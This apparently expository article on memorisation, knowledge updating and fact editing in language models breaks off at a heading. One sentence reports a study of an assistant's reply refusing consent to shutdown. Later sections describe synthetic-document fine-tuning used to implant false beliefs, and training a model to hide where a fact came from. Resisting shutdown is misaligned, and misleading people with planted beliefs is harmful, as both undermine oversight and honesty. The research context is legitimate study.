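p(passage | prompt) = p(x₁ | prompt) × p(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × …

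If the model samples each token according to its probability, small doubts add up quickly:

| Probability of each correct token | Chance of reciting 50 tokens | Chance of reciting 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5% | Practically zero |
| 0.99 | 61% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 95% | 37% |

Greedy decoding tolerates lower probabilities, because the correct token only has to be more probable than every other token. A probability above 0.5 guarantees this. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.6 would recite the whole passage perfectly, with an average loss of 0.51. A model that gave 999 correct tokens a probability of 0.99 and one a probability of 0.1, with a wrong token at 0.8 in that position, would have an average loss of only 0.012, but its recitation would go wrong there. It would then generate the remaining tokens from a context that no longer matched the book.

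Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, found both effects in LoRA adapters. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to produce a set text in response to a key, and varied the adapter's rank, r, and the text's length, ℓ. A power law described how far training reduced the average loss per token:

ΔL = C r^α ℓ^(−β) + b

C, α and β are positive constants fitted to the model and the kind of text, and b is an offset. Doubling the rank multiplies the first term by 2^α, while doubling the length divides it by 2^β. The law fitted the Llama results closely, with R² of at least 0.98. The researchers left out runs whose final loss was below about 0.69, so the law describes texts that a model has only partly memorised.

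The law predicts average loss, which is a poor predictor of recitation. In tests on random text, some tokens stayed below a probability of 0.5 even as the rank increased, and the position of the first such token had a correlation of 0.91 with the position where recitation first failed. A probability above 0.5 guarantees that a token is the most likely choice, but a token at 0.3 can also be the most likely if no other token has a higher probability.

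Xu and colleagues then computed the loss only on tokens that were still below the threshold. For Qwen with an adapter of rank 128, this raised the share of correctly recited random tokens from 40 to 100 per cent. The adapter already had enough capacity for the text, but much of ordinary fine-tuning went towards tokens the model had already learned.

A model can run out of room for memorised text, or at least have trouble using the room it has. In *Beyond Memorization*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, to recite random 25-token passages when given their identifiers. With 50,000 training passages, it recited more than 70 per cent of those tested, but with more than 100,000 it recited almost none. The researchers attribute this to training that failed to converge, so the weights might be able to hold more. A few hundred newspaper reports are far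 below the level at which recall failed, so lack of room is unlikely to be why a model fails to name the *Bulletin*.

### Whole books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They moved a 100-token window through each book and calculated the probability that the model assigned to the second half given the first. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average probability of about 87 per cent per token. Apart from copyright notices and well-known quotations, no passage from books published after a model's training came close to this threshold.

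Most models had memorised little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6 per cent of random passages from a large book collection, but had memorised a few very popular books almost completely. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) also found in *Memorization* that more popular books were easier to extract, probably because the training data contained more copies of them.

Prompt length mattered here too. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts. Both tests used the same book and weights, so most of what the short prompts missed was in the weights.

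The researchers also got the model to regenerate nearly all of one popular novel from its opening words. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so they had to insert the heading of the next chapter. Their program kept count of the chapters, so the result doesn't show that the model could track its position in the book.

A model's ability to recite a passage doesn't reliably show where it learned the passage either. Phi 4, a model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, could complete a few passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were quotations from the King James Bible, a speech by Barack Obama and other widely copied texts, so the model had probably learned them from other documents.

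### Forgetting and relearning

A model can also gain and lose memorised text during training. Leybzon (2024), in *The Impact of Training Order on Memorization and Forgetting*, tested 112 saved versions of OLMo 7B on the openings of 1.2 million training documents. The model had to produce 32 tokens exactly after reading the previous 32. It succeeded on 44,559 documents in at least one version, on 26,423 in the final version, and on only 1,127 in every version saved after training began.

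Three quarters of the way through training, the model could recite 24,687 openings. Of these, 4,722 were new since the previous saved version, but all except 129 had been recitable at some earlier point. By the next version the model had lost 4,538, all but 102 of which later returned. The test probably exaggerates the forgetting, since an opening fails if even one correct token ranks second. Many of the "forgotten" openings were probably still stored in the weights, but slightly too weakly for exact recitation.

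Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) suggest why some texts need repetition to be memorised in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. In the Pythia models, they compared the direction in which training moves the weights with the direction that would reduce the loss on a given passage. For memorised passages that appeared more than five times in the training data, updates from other text tended to increase the loss. Other training kept overwriting these passages, and further copies restored them. For memorised passages that appeared five times or fewer, updates from other text had little average effect. The explanation is tentative because the study used only 32 passages of each kind and simulated the updates.

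*Hubble* (2025) reports a similar need for repetition. Its models remembered passages inserted 256 times best once they had seen every copy, then began to forget them. In *Memorization Sinks* (2025), a model that saw the same sequence every 40 training steps kept learning it and partly forgetting it.

Researchers disagree about how much the order of training data matters. *Pythia* (2023) found memorised sequences spread through the training order roughly as chance would predict, while *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) found that order strongly affected loss. Some of the disagreement may arise because loss can reflect changes too small to make a model able to recite a sequence.

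The moment when a model becomes able to recite a text also does not show when it trained on that text. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) found that training on different text that shared token sequences with some forgotten email addresses made them extractable again.

### Working out order by reciting

In principle, a model that can recite a passage can work out the order of its contents by writing the passage out first. Zhu and colleagues tested this for neighbouring sentences. They trained GPT-2 Large for 100 passes on Wikipedia passages labelled with identifiers, then gave it an identifier and asked for a particular sentence. The table shows the percentage of exact answers.

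| Sentence requested | Direct answer | After reciting the passage | With the passage in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 97.5 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Last | 0.0 | 85.0 | 87.5 |
| The one after a given sentence | 81.0 | 85.0 | 96.0 |
| The one before a given sentence | 18.5 | 81.0 | 79.0 |

The weights contained the order of these sentences, since the model could find the preceding sentence after reciting the passage, but it usually couldn't when asked directly. This is the best evidence so far that training can store the order of a text without enabling the model to use it to answer an ordinary question. However, the passages were short, the model had practised reciting before it answered, and the identifier indicated where to begin.

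Without an identifier, the model first has to find the right passage. On a set of general-knowledge questions, reciting raised the larger GPT-2 XL's accuracy only from 12.6 to 16.1 per cent, and its recitations were often inaccurate.

Shuffling the sentences during training also let GPT-2 Large produce any numbered sentence directly, with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but the training text included each sentence's number. Shuffling a novel without such numbers might make its facts easier to retrieve while removing the original order from the training text.

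*Anchor function* (2024) found that GPT-4 had the same difficulty giving the previous line of a poem as giving the previous sentence of *Pride and Prejudice*. Models can overcome this for famous texts by reciting the passage first, even without special training. In *RECALL*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B for the lines surrounding a given line, then asked which one came before it. This worked for every well-known speech, poem and nursery rhyme they tested.

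They suggest that repeated phrases such as titles help by leading the model back to an earlier part of the text. In a small experiment, they trained a model on sequences like 79, 155, 264, 79. Given 264, it could produce 79 and then 155, which had come before 264 in training. A title repeated at the end of a document could similarly lead the model back to the beginning.

These experiments don't settle whether a model could compare two distant scenes in a novel. It could start from one scene and recite until it reached the other, but scenes 25,000 words apart are roughly 33,000 tokens apart. Even with a 99.99 per cent chance of continuing correctly at each token, the model would recite the whole stretch correctly only about 4 per cent of the time. If it never reached the second scene, that scene might come earlier in the book, or the recitation might have gone wrong. A direct test would train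 a model until it could recite a whole unfamiliar book, then ask about distant passages with and without recitation.

### Tracing an output from outside

Researchers can investigate where an output came from using information that the model doesn't have. Influence functions estimate how an output would change if training had given a particular text slightly more weight:

influence of z on f ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

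Here z is a training text, θ is the model's weights, L is the loss, and f is a measure of the output, such as its log-probability. H contains the second derivatives of the training loss, which describe how its gradient changes as the weights change. The term −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ) estimates how the weights would shift, and ∇f(θ) converts that shift into a change in the output.

Calculating this exactly for a large model is impractical. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation for models with up to 52 billion parameters. They examined one output in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. The most influential text they found for the largest model was a scene from a science fiction novel in which a ship's computer is sorry that its crew is leaving. The scene shared few words with the reply,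 so a text can influence an answer without being its source in the ordinary sense. Outputs typically depended on many texts.

Grosse and colleagues also found that a text's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order. This result supports the reversal experiments, which used a quite different method. But the influence estimates apply only to small changes around the finished weights, and can differ from the actual effect of retraining without a text. The researchers also left out the attention layers and searched only part of the training data.

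If the developer has released the training data, an output can be traced more literally by searching the data for its exact words. Carlini and colleagues used a suffix array, which lists every position in a collection in alphabetical order of the text that starts there, so a program can quickly find all the copies of a string. A search shows which documents contain the words and, if the developer has also published the training order, when the model trained on them. It can't show which of several copies the model learned from, and it misses documents that express the same fact differently.

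An observer without access to the training data can sometimes detect that a model was trained on a particular passage. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia text with LoRA, then compared its loss on training passages with its loss on unseen ones. Given one of each, an observer who chose the passage with the lower loss would identify the training passage about 79 per cent of the time. The weights thus contain some evidence that the model trained on a passage, but this method doesn't reveal the document it came from or the date.

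The model itself can't use any of these methods. When someone asks where it learned that Castane closed the bridge, it can't search its training data or calculate each document's influence.

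## Updating a model by training on new documents

Developers who fine-tune a model on recent documents usually want current answers and may not mind if the model can't identify their sources. The missing source information still causes problems, because new documents often contradict old ones and the model needs a way to determine which is current.

Suppose Mirela Castane closed the Orrin Bridge as the Orrin Valley's county engineer, and hundreds of reports from earlier training give her that title. At the end of August she leaves the post, and the developer trains the model on this invented notice:

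> The Orrin Valley's new county engineer is Tomas Verrel, who took office on 1 September.

Training on the old reports raised the probability of "Castane" after "county engineer", and training on the notice raises the probability of "Verrel". The notice doesn't mention Castane, and nothing in the old reports marks them as out of date. A reader with both texts could compare their dates. But in the model's weights, both names are candidates for the next word, and the trace of training order that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found is too weak at the level of individual statements to show which name is current.

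### Five tests of the update

| Question | Wording | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Who is the Orrin Valley's county engineer? | Tomas Verrel |
| Reversed | What post does Tomas Verrel hold? | County engineer |
| Consequence | The county engineer has to sign before a bridge can reopen. Who signs for the Orrin Bridge? | Tomas Verrel |
| Previous holder | Who was county engineer before Verrel? | Mirela Castane |
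| Start date | Since when has Verrel held the post? | 1 September |

The wording of the notice determines which question counts as reversed. If the notice had begun "Tomas Verrel took office as county engineer", the reversed question would have been "Who is the county engineer?", which is what most people would ask.

A model that replaced Castane's name with Verrel's everywhere would pass the first three tests, but it might also wrongly attribute the May bridge closure to Verrel. The question about the previous holder tests whether the update preserved what the model had learned about the past. The notice doesn't contain the answer, so the model has to combine the notice with what it learned from the old reports.

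### Training on the documents alone

The simplest method is to continue next-token training on the new documents. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which occurred after the model's original training data ended. The trained model got every detail right on only 9 per cent of questions. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid that year, it scored 7 per cent.

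The disasters were new to the model but contradicted nothing it had learned. The Knowledge Update Playground, a test from Li and Goyal's *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (2025), is closer to Verrel's appointment because its invented news changes facts about known entities. The best models trained on the news alone scored below 2 per cent on indirect questions, which require reasoning from the changed facts. Such a model might name Verrel as county engineer and still send the bridge papers to Castane.

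Plain training on new documents can even make a model worse at answering questions about them. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on 265 articles and short books, and it then did worse than the original model on multiple-choice questions about those texts. They suggest that heavy training on such a narrow set of texts may have damaged the model's general command of English, and that the texts stated each fact in too few ways.

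### Generating more text from one source

Allen-Zhu and Li used biographies to show that varied wording makes facts easier to extract. A developer with only one document can have a language model write the variations. Yang and colleagues' program, EntiGraph, lists the people, places and concepts in a document, then writes a new text about how the members of each pair or group of three are related in the original.

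EntiGraph expanded the source documents from 1.3 million tokens to 455 million tokens of synthetic text. Training on this text raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 39.5 to 56.2 per cent, where guessing would give 25. The original model scored 60.4 per cent when a search program put relevant passages in its prompt, so training achieved about 80 per cent of the improvement that came from supplying the passages. The trained model scored 62.6 per cent when it was also given relevant passages.

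The generated texts contain no new information, so Yang and colleagues used a simple mathematical model to explain why they help. It treats the source as a network of entities joined by stated relations, and assumes that training memorises stated relations only. Each generated text picks two entities and, if a chain of relations connects them, states some of the links that the source left implicit. After t generated texts, the share of relations the model knows is roughly

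p + C(1 − Σₖ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here p is the share of relations that the source states outright, and C is the further share that follows from it. Some missing relations are more likely than others to appear in a given text. aₖ is the chance that a relation of kind k appears, and μ(k) is the proportion of that kind. Accuracy rises quickly while common relations remain to be filled in, then levels off at p + C.

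That ceiling affects the county engineer. A program given only the notice can write thousands of texts about Verrel, but none can truthfully name Castane as the previous holder. To include that fact, the developer would also have to give the program the old reports.

Later work found that the amount of generated text matters more than an elaborate method for producing it. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used seven fixed prompts that asked a model, for example, to explain a passage's key concepts, draw out its implications or discuss it as two readers might. They applied the prompts repeatedly to 200 Wikipedia passages to generate 120 million tokens, about 4,000 times the length of the source. Training on this text raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on questions about the passages from 31.3 to 91.3 per cent, almost the same as its score with the passages in the prompt (91.4 per cent).

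With the same number of tokens, simple rewording reached 86.9 per cent and generated questions with answers reached 89.6 per cent. SEAL, which uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the texts, did best with small amounts of text but stalled at 74.2 per cent because its texts became repetitive. Yang and colleagues had found that rewording soon stopped helping much, but they generated at most 38 million tokens of reworded text, and their questions were about long articles, where an answer may depend on several parts of the text.

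At Tang and colleagues' ratio, the 15-word notice about Verrel would become 60,000 words. They acknowledge that their tests didn't cover rapidly changing knowledge, so a high score on settled facts doesn't show that their method can replace an old answer.

Developers can also vary the input without writing new text. *KItCAT* (2026) corrupts random tokens in the training text to stop the model from relying on incidental patterns. This improved the model's later answers, and combining it with generated rewordings improved them further.

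### Learning from a copy that has the text

A model usually answers well when the relevant document is in its prompt. Context distillation, which *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) described in an early form, uses this ability to train the weights. One copy of the model, the teacher, has the document in its prompt. Another copy, the student, gets the same question without the document and learns to give the same answer. The quantity to reduce is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions:

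Σ_y p_teacher(y | document, question) × log [p_teacher(y | document, question) / p_student(y | question)]

The sum is over the possible answers y, and in practice the training program computes it one token at a time. The sum is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) explains that the student learns more from the teacher's probabilities than from a written answer, because they cover every possible next token. If the teacher gives "Verrel" 0.95 and "Castane" 0.03, the student learns from both numbers.

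News doesn't come with questions, so Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, split each document at sentence boundaries instead. Suppose the notice continues, "The county engineer, Verrel, expects to reopen the bridge in October." The teacher reads the first sentence before predicting the second, so it gives Verrel's name a high probability. The student sees only the second sentence and has to predict the name from its weights.

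Shenfeld and colleagues used on-policy training, in which the student generates its own answers and the teacher, with extra material in its prompt, provides its probabilities at each token. They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers generated from the disaster articles, a data set about five times as long as the articles.

| Training | Every detail correct | Indirect questions |
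|---|---|---|
| Articles alone | 9% | 7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| On-policy distillation | 89% | 98% |
| None, with the right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

The 98 per cent result suggests that a model can use newly trained facts quite flexibly, at least when nothing contradicts them. The method took about two and a half times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) presents a more efficient version.

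Researchers still disagree about whether the student should write the answers. On two sets of questions about documents, *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that purely on-policy training was consistently weaker than training on text written by the teacher. On-policy training was least efficient where the document contained the most information the student couldn't have guessed. A student that has never seen the name Verrel will mostly write answers about Castane, which gives the teacher few chances to show what should follow "Verrel".

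Distillation separates a fact from its source by design, because it trains the student to answer without the document as if the document were in front of it. Shenfeld and colleagues noticed that their students sometimes began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text...", although they had no text. The researchers treated this as a fault and suppressed it by leaving the first few tokens out of the loss. The phrases named no document, so they weren't source memory, but suppressing them shows how little this kind of training rewards a record of where an answer came from.

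### Dates in the training text

If every training document begins with its date, the old and new reports no longer have to compete. Training can raise both

p(Castane | June, the county engineer is) and p(Verrel | October, the county engineer is)

because these are predictions from different contexts. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) tested this idea on T5, an early Google model, with a separate question for each year in which a fact held. Training on news helped a good deal, and adding dates to the start of the text improved the model's memory for such facts further. Dates also made it cheaper to update the model when newer text arrived.

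A date at the start of a document helps more with "Who was county engineer in June?" than with "Since when has Verrel held the post?" The second question is then reversed, because it gives the name and asks for a date that came before it in the text. The notice about Verrel avoids this problem by giving his starting date after his name. *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (2024) compared ways of writing dates using small models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The models recalled dates poorly, with 12.3 per cent accuracy for the best format.

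If a question has no date, the model has to assume one, and the date it assumes may be too early. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, estimates of this date based on how well models predict text from different periods differed from the end of the training data by an average of 2.71 years. For OLMo 7B, the estimate was three years too early. Estimates based on verb tenses were much closer, so the assumed date depends partly on how it is measured. A few documents about Verrel are unlikely to change it much by either measure.

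Dates in the text record when a fact held, which may be long before the model learns it. For example, a developer might train the model in December on a report dated June. A model could therefore answer all five questions about the county engineer correctly without being able to identify which round of training taught it about Verrel.

### Forgetting and invented answers

Padmanabhan and colleagues measured what an update costs. They trained models for one pass on 5,000 invented news passages from Li and Goyal's test, then gave them 500 multiple-choice questions whose wrong options included outdated facts. They also retested the models' older skills. These are the percentages for Qwen2.5-7B:

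| Training | Updated facts | Following instructions | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 35.6 | 75.9 | 43.5 | 78.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, tuned to limit forgetting | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 |
| Distillation from earlier sentences | 44.2 | 77.7 | 44.3 | 76.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning halved the model's mathematics score, although the news had nothing to do with mathematics. A different learning rate prevented most of that loss and lowered the score on the new facts by less than five points. With distillation, the model learned more of the new facts and forgot little. But it still scored only 44.2 per cent, choosing a wrong option, possibly the outdated one, more than half the time.

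The damage mostly affected skills acquired in post-training, the later stage that trains models to follow instructions and solve problems. Skills that had gained more from post-training lost more in the update, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in a fourth. Fine-tuning on raw documents seems to push a model back towards its state before post-training. Forgetting was generally milder with biomedical articles, about which the models already had more knowledge.

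One explanation for distillation's advantage is that its targets come from the model itself, so learning them requires fewer unrelated changes to the weights. *MixSD* (2026) uses a similar idea, replacing the written answers in the training data with ones that express the same fact in words to which the model already assigns high probability. But Padmanabhan and colleagues found no consistent link between how much a model's predictions on the new documents had changed and how much it forgot. The correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.54, so the explanation is incomplete.

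Training on unfamiliar text can also make a model invent more. Yang and colleagues asked their models to summarise articles from memory, had GPT-4 split each summary into separate claims, and checked the claims against the article. When asked for more detail, the model trained on the original articles made more false claims but added almost no important true ones. The model trained on EntiGraph's texts added important true claims with only a small rise in false ones. The model trained on the original articles had apparently learned to write confidently about them without learning much of their content. A model trained only on the short notice might likewise invent a career for Verrel when asked about it.

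### Synthetic documents and depth of belief

In synthetic document fine-tuning, a developer starts with a claim and trains the model on thousands of generated documents, all written as if the claim were true. AI safety researchers mostly use this method to give models false beliefs for experiments, which makes it a demanding test of whether training can override what a model has already learned.

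For each claim, *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) started with several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim was true. A language model then proposed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, wrote documents of those types, and revised them once. For each claim, the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B with LoRA on 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The documents for one claim cost about $80.

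They tested 24 false claims of four kinds: events after the model's training data ended, plausible events before then, subtle technical errors, and egregious errors such as gravity following an inverse cube law. To measure how deeply a model believed a claim, they looked at three things:

- whether the model used the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for an oven after learning a false baking temperature
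- whether it kept to the claim when told to doubt its training, or when another model argued against it
- whether a probe for true and false statements treated the claim as true

Synthetic documents did well on all three, except when the claims were egregious. Putting the claim in the prompt also affected how the model handled related tasks, but the model often gave up the claim when challenged. Editing the weights directly, which the next section describes, changed some answers but did not produce a consistent belief. Models rarely gave up a belief learned from synthetic documents when they reasoned for longer, and they changed sides partway through their reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases.

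Variety had the same kind of effect as in the biographies. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of one description answered direct questions about as well as one trained on 40,000 varied documents, but it did much worse on questions about consequences. If the developer asked only who the county engineer was, training on paraphrases of the notice would seem sufficient.

Verrel's appointment is a plausible event, so it belongs with the claims that were easiest to implant. But Slocum and colleagues counted it as success when the model came to represent the new claim as true and the original as false. Here the model needs to learn that Castane stopped being county engineer on 1 September while still representing it as true that Castane held the office in May. None of their tests required a model to keep the old fact with an end date, so the developer would need documents that describe both periods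 and a separate test of whether the model still knows who held the office before.

As a side effect, trained models tended to mention the claim when it was barely relevant. Adding ordinary web pages to the training data reduced this, as did starting every synthetic document with a fixed tag and leaving the tag out of the loss. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* that models trained with this method also became worse at telling real entities from invented ones, although their scores on three standard tests of ability hardly changed.

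### Documents labelled false

Slocum and colleagues also put a warning at the top of every training document. The short version described the document as "a synthetic document inserted into LLM training data" to make models believe something false. A longer version summarised the false claims and pointed out which parts were wrong. Both warnings weakened the model's belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on its belief in more plausible ones. A more conspicuous warning, that the document was a fake from "Makebelievistan", was no more effective.

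The models could understand the warnings, since they easily recognised a labelled document as false when the researchers showed it to them and asked whether to trust it. But training on the same documents still taught them the claim.

The training loss probably explains this. A warning at the top of a document, like the heading "issue 12", does little to help the model predict later sentences, so the weights tie the claim mainly to its subject. A later question about the subject then brings back the claim without the warning. Consistent with this, the fixed tag in Slocum and colleagues' recipe affected how readily a model mentioned the claim, but the model still treated the claim as true when asked without the tag.

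One framing that did work was to train a model on conversations that began with the false description, a statement that it was false, and an instruction to pretend it was true. When the instruction was later absent, the model showed no belief in the claims. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The model could also have copied the claims from the description without storing them, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the longer warning also summarised the claims and gave little protection. The same instruction also worked less well in documents than in conversations.

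The models' belief was also equally strong whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did find that models learned more from text tagged as reliable, but the tags had consistently signalled reliability in earlier training.

The developer in the Orrin Valley might put the old reports back into the training data with "This article is out of date" at the top. The claim that Castane is county engineer is entirely plausible, so the label may do little to stop the model from learning it again. Rewriting the sentence itself as "Castane, who was county engineer until the end of August, closed the bridge" would probably be safer, because the model would then learn the time limit as part of the statement. These are predictions, since Slocum and colleagues tested false claims rather than outdated ones.

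Researchers who want a model to believe a claim may train it not to name its source. Sutradhar and Roger trained a single model to believe whatever false fact appeared in a marked place in its prompt. After training on 10,000 facts, the model answered simple questions about other facts by acting on them without citing the prompt 86 per cent of the time, up from 9 per cent before training. They counted an answer as a failure if it used the fact but attributed it to the prompt, and they added reinforcement learning to discourage such answers. The model did worst on events after its training data ended, the category that includes Verrel's appointment. With no earlier knowledge of these events, it tended to say, correctly, that the information came from the prompt.

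## Editing single facts in the weights

Instead of training the model on the notice about Tomas Verrel, the developer could try to change a single answer. Knowledge editing treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object (here the Orrin Valley, its county engineer, and Mirela Castane). It changes selected weights so that the model gives a new object. The best-known methods, ROME and MEMIT, date from 2022, and both rely on a particular account of what feed-forward layers do.

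### Keys and values in a feed-forward layer

The feed-forward network in each layer has two weight matrices with a simple function, f, between them. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) treat the first matrix as a list of keys, k₁, k₂ and so on, and the second as a list of values, v₁, v₂ and so on. For a token's state x, the layer computes

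mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

feed-forward(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …

The function f sets negative numbers to zero. Each key detects a pattern. When the state matches that pattern, mᵢ is large, and the layer adds a large amount of vᵢ to its output.

Geva and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 keys in each layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that matched it most strongly and asked experts what the pieces had in common. The experts found at least one pattern for every key. For example, one key in the top layer responded to text about television shows. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to particular words, while keys in the upper layers responded more often to topics.

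These results don't mean each fact has its own key and value. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's key-value pairs. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top-scoring word was not the top-scoring word for any single value in it.

### The ROME edit

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed ROME (rank-one model editing) from this account. They first used causal tracing to find the layers that matter:

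1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save its internal states.
2. Add random noise to the tokens of the subject, "The Space Needle", and run the prompt again. The model becomes less likely to answer "Seattle".
3. Repeat the noisy run with one saved state put back, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability that GPT-2 XL gave to the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state of the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the outputs of consecutive feed-forward layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject as the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

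ROME next computes a key for the subject. It treats the list of matches (m₁, m₂, …) as one key, k, and the second matrix, W, as a memory that turns the key into a value, Wk. To edit a fact about the Orrin Valley, a program puts each of 50 short random texts in front of the name, records the list of matches at the name's last token, and averages the 50 lists to get k\*. Averaging helps the edit work whatever text comes before the name.

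The program then computes the new value, without yet changing any weights. It uses gradient descent to search for a vector v\* that would make the model complete "The Orrin Valley's county engineer is" with "Tomas Verrel" if the layer produced it at that token. A second term in the objective keeps the model's completions of "The Orrin Valley is a" close to what they were.

Finally, the program replaces W with a matrix Ŵ that satisfies Ŵk\* = v\* and disturbs the existing memories as little as possible. Let the columns of K be the keys already in use and the columns of V their values. If W is the matrix that minimises the squared error ‖WK − V‖², then

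WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

Minimising the same error under the condition Ŵk\* = v\* adds a term with an unknown vector, Λ:

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, gives

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The condition Ŵk\* = v\* then fixes Λ:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The full set of keys a model uses is unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text. The change to W is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, so it has rank one, the lowest rank a LoRA update can have.

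The formula also predicts how far an edit will spread. For any other key k, the layer's output changes by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

The fraction is 1 for the edited key and close to 0 for an unrelated one. A reworded question about the Orrin Valley produces nearly the same key, so it gets nearly the full change. A question that mentions only Verrel gets almost none.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. An edit succeeded if the model then gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. For similar subjects, whose answers should stay the same, the old answer had to remain more probable. These are the percentages for GPT-2 XL, with one edit at a time:

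| Method | Edited statement | Reworded statement | Similar subjects unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME changed the chosen fact as reliably as fine-tuning and did far less damage to similar facts. After an edit that gave the model a false fact about Curie, it also wrote, falsely, that he had often collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister, so the edit affected more than one fixed answer.

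### From one edit to thousands

ROME changes one fact at a time. When researchers applied it repeatedly to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, it worked well for about ten edits but had begun to degrade by 32. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT to make many edits together. For each fact, MEMIT works out what state the subject's last token should have at the end of a range of layers, which in GPT-J runs from layer 3 to layer 8. It then adjusts the layers in order. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the missing change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. The change to each layer's matrix is

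Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ holds the new keys, R is the difference between the desired values and the layer's current outputs, and C₀ summarises the old keys. A larger C₀ preserves old memories better but makes the new ones less accurate. MEMIT finds the best compromise across all the facts, whereas ROME requires its one new association to hold exactly.

After 10,000 edits in one batch, GPT-J preferred the new answer for 98.9 per cent of the edited statements and 88.6 per cent of the reworded versions of them. It kept the old answer for 73.7 per cent of similar subjects, down from 83.5 per cent before editing. After the same number of ROME edits, all three scores were about 50 per cent, the level expected by chance.

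Keeping a model up to date with the news would mean editing it repeatedly, which is harder than making one large batch of edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes how a model loses knowledge as edits accumulate, slowly at first and then abruptly. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found that even a single ROME edit raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and to more than a million in extreme cases. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity rose only from 7.4 to 8.1.

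### Consequences, multi-hop questions and reversals

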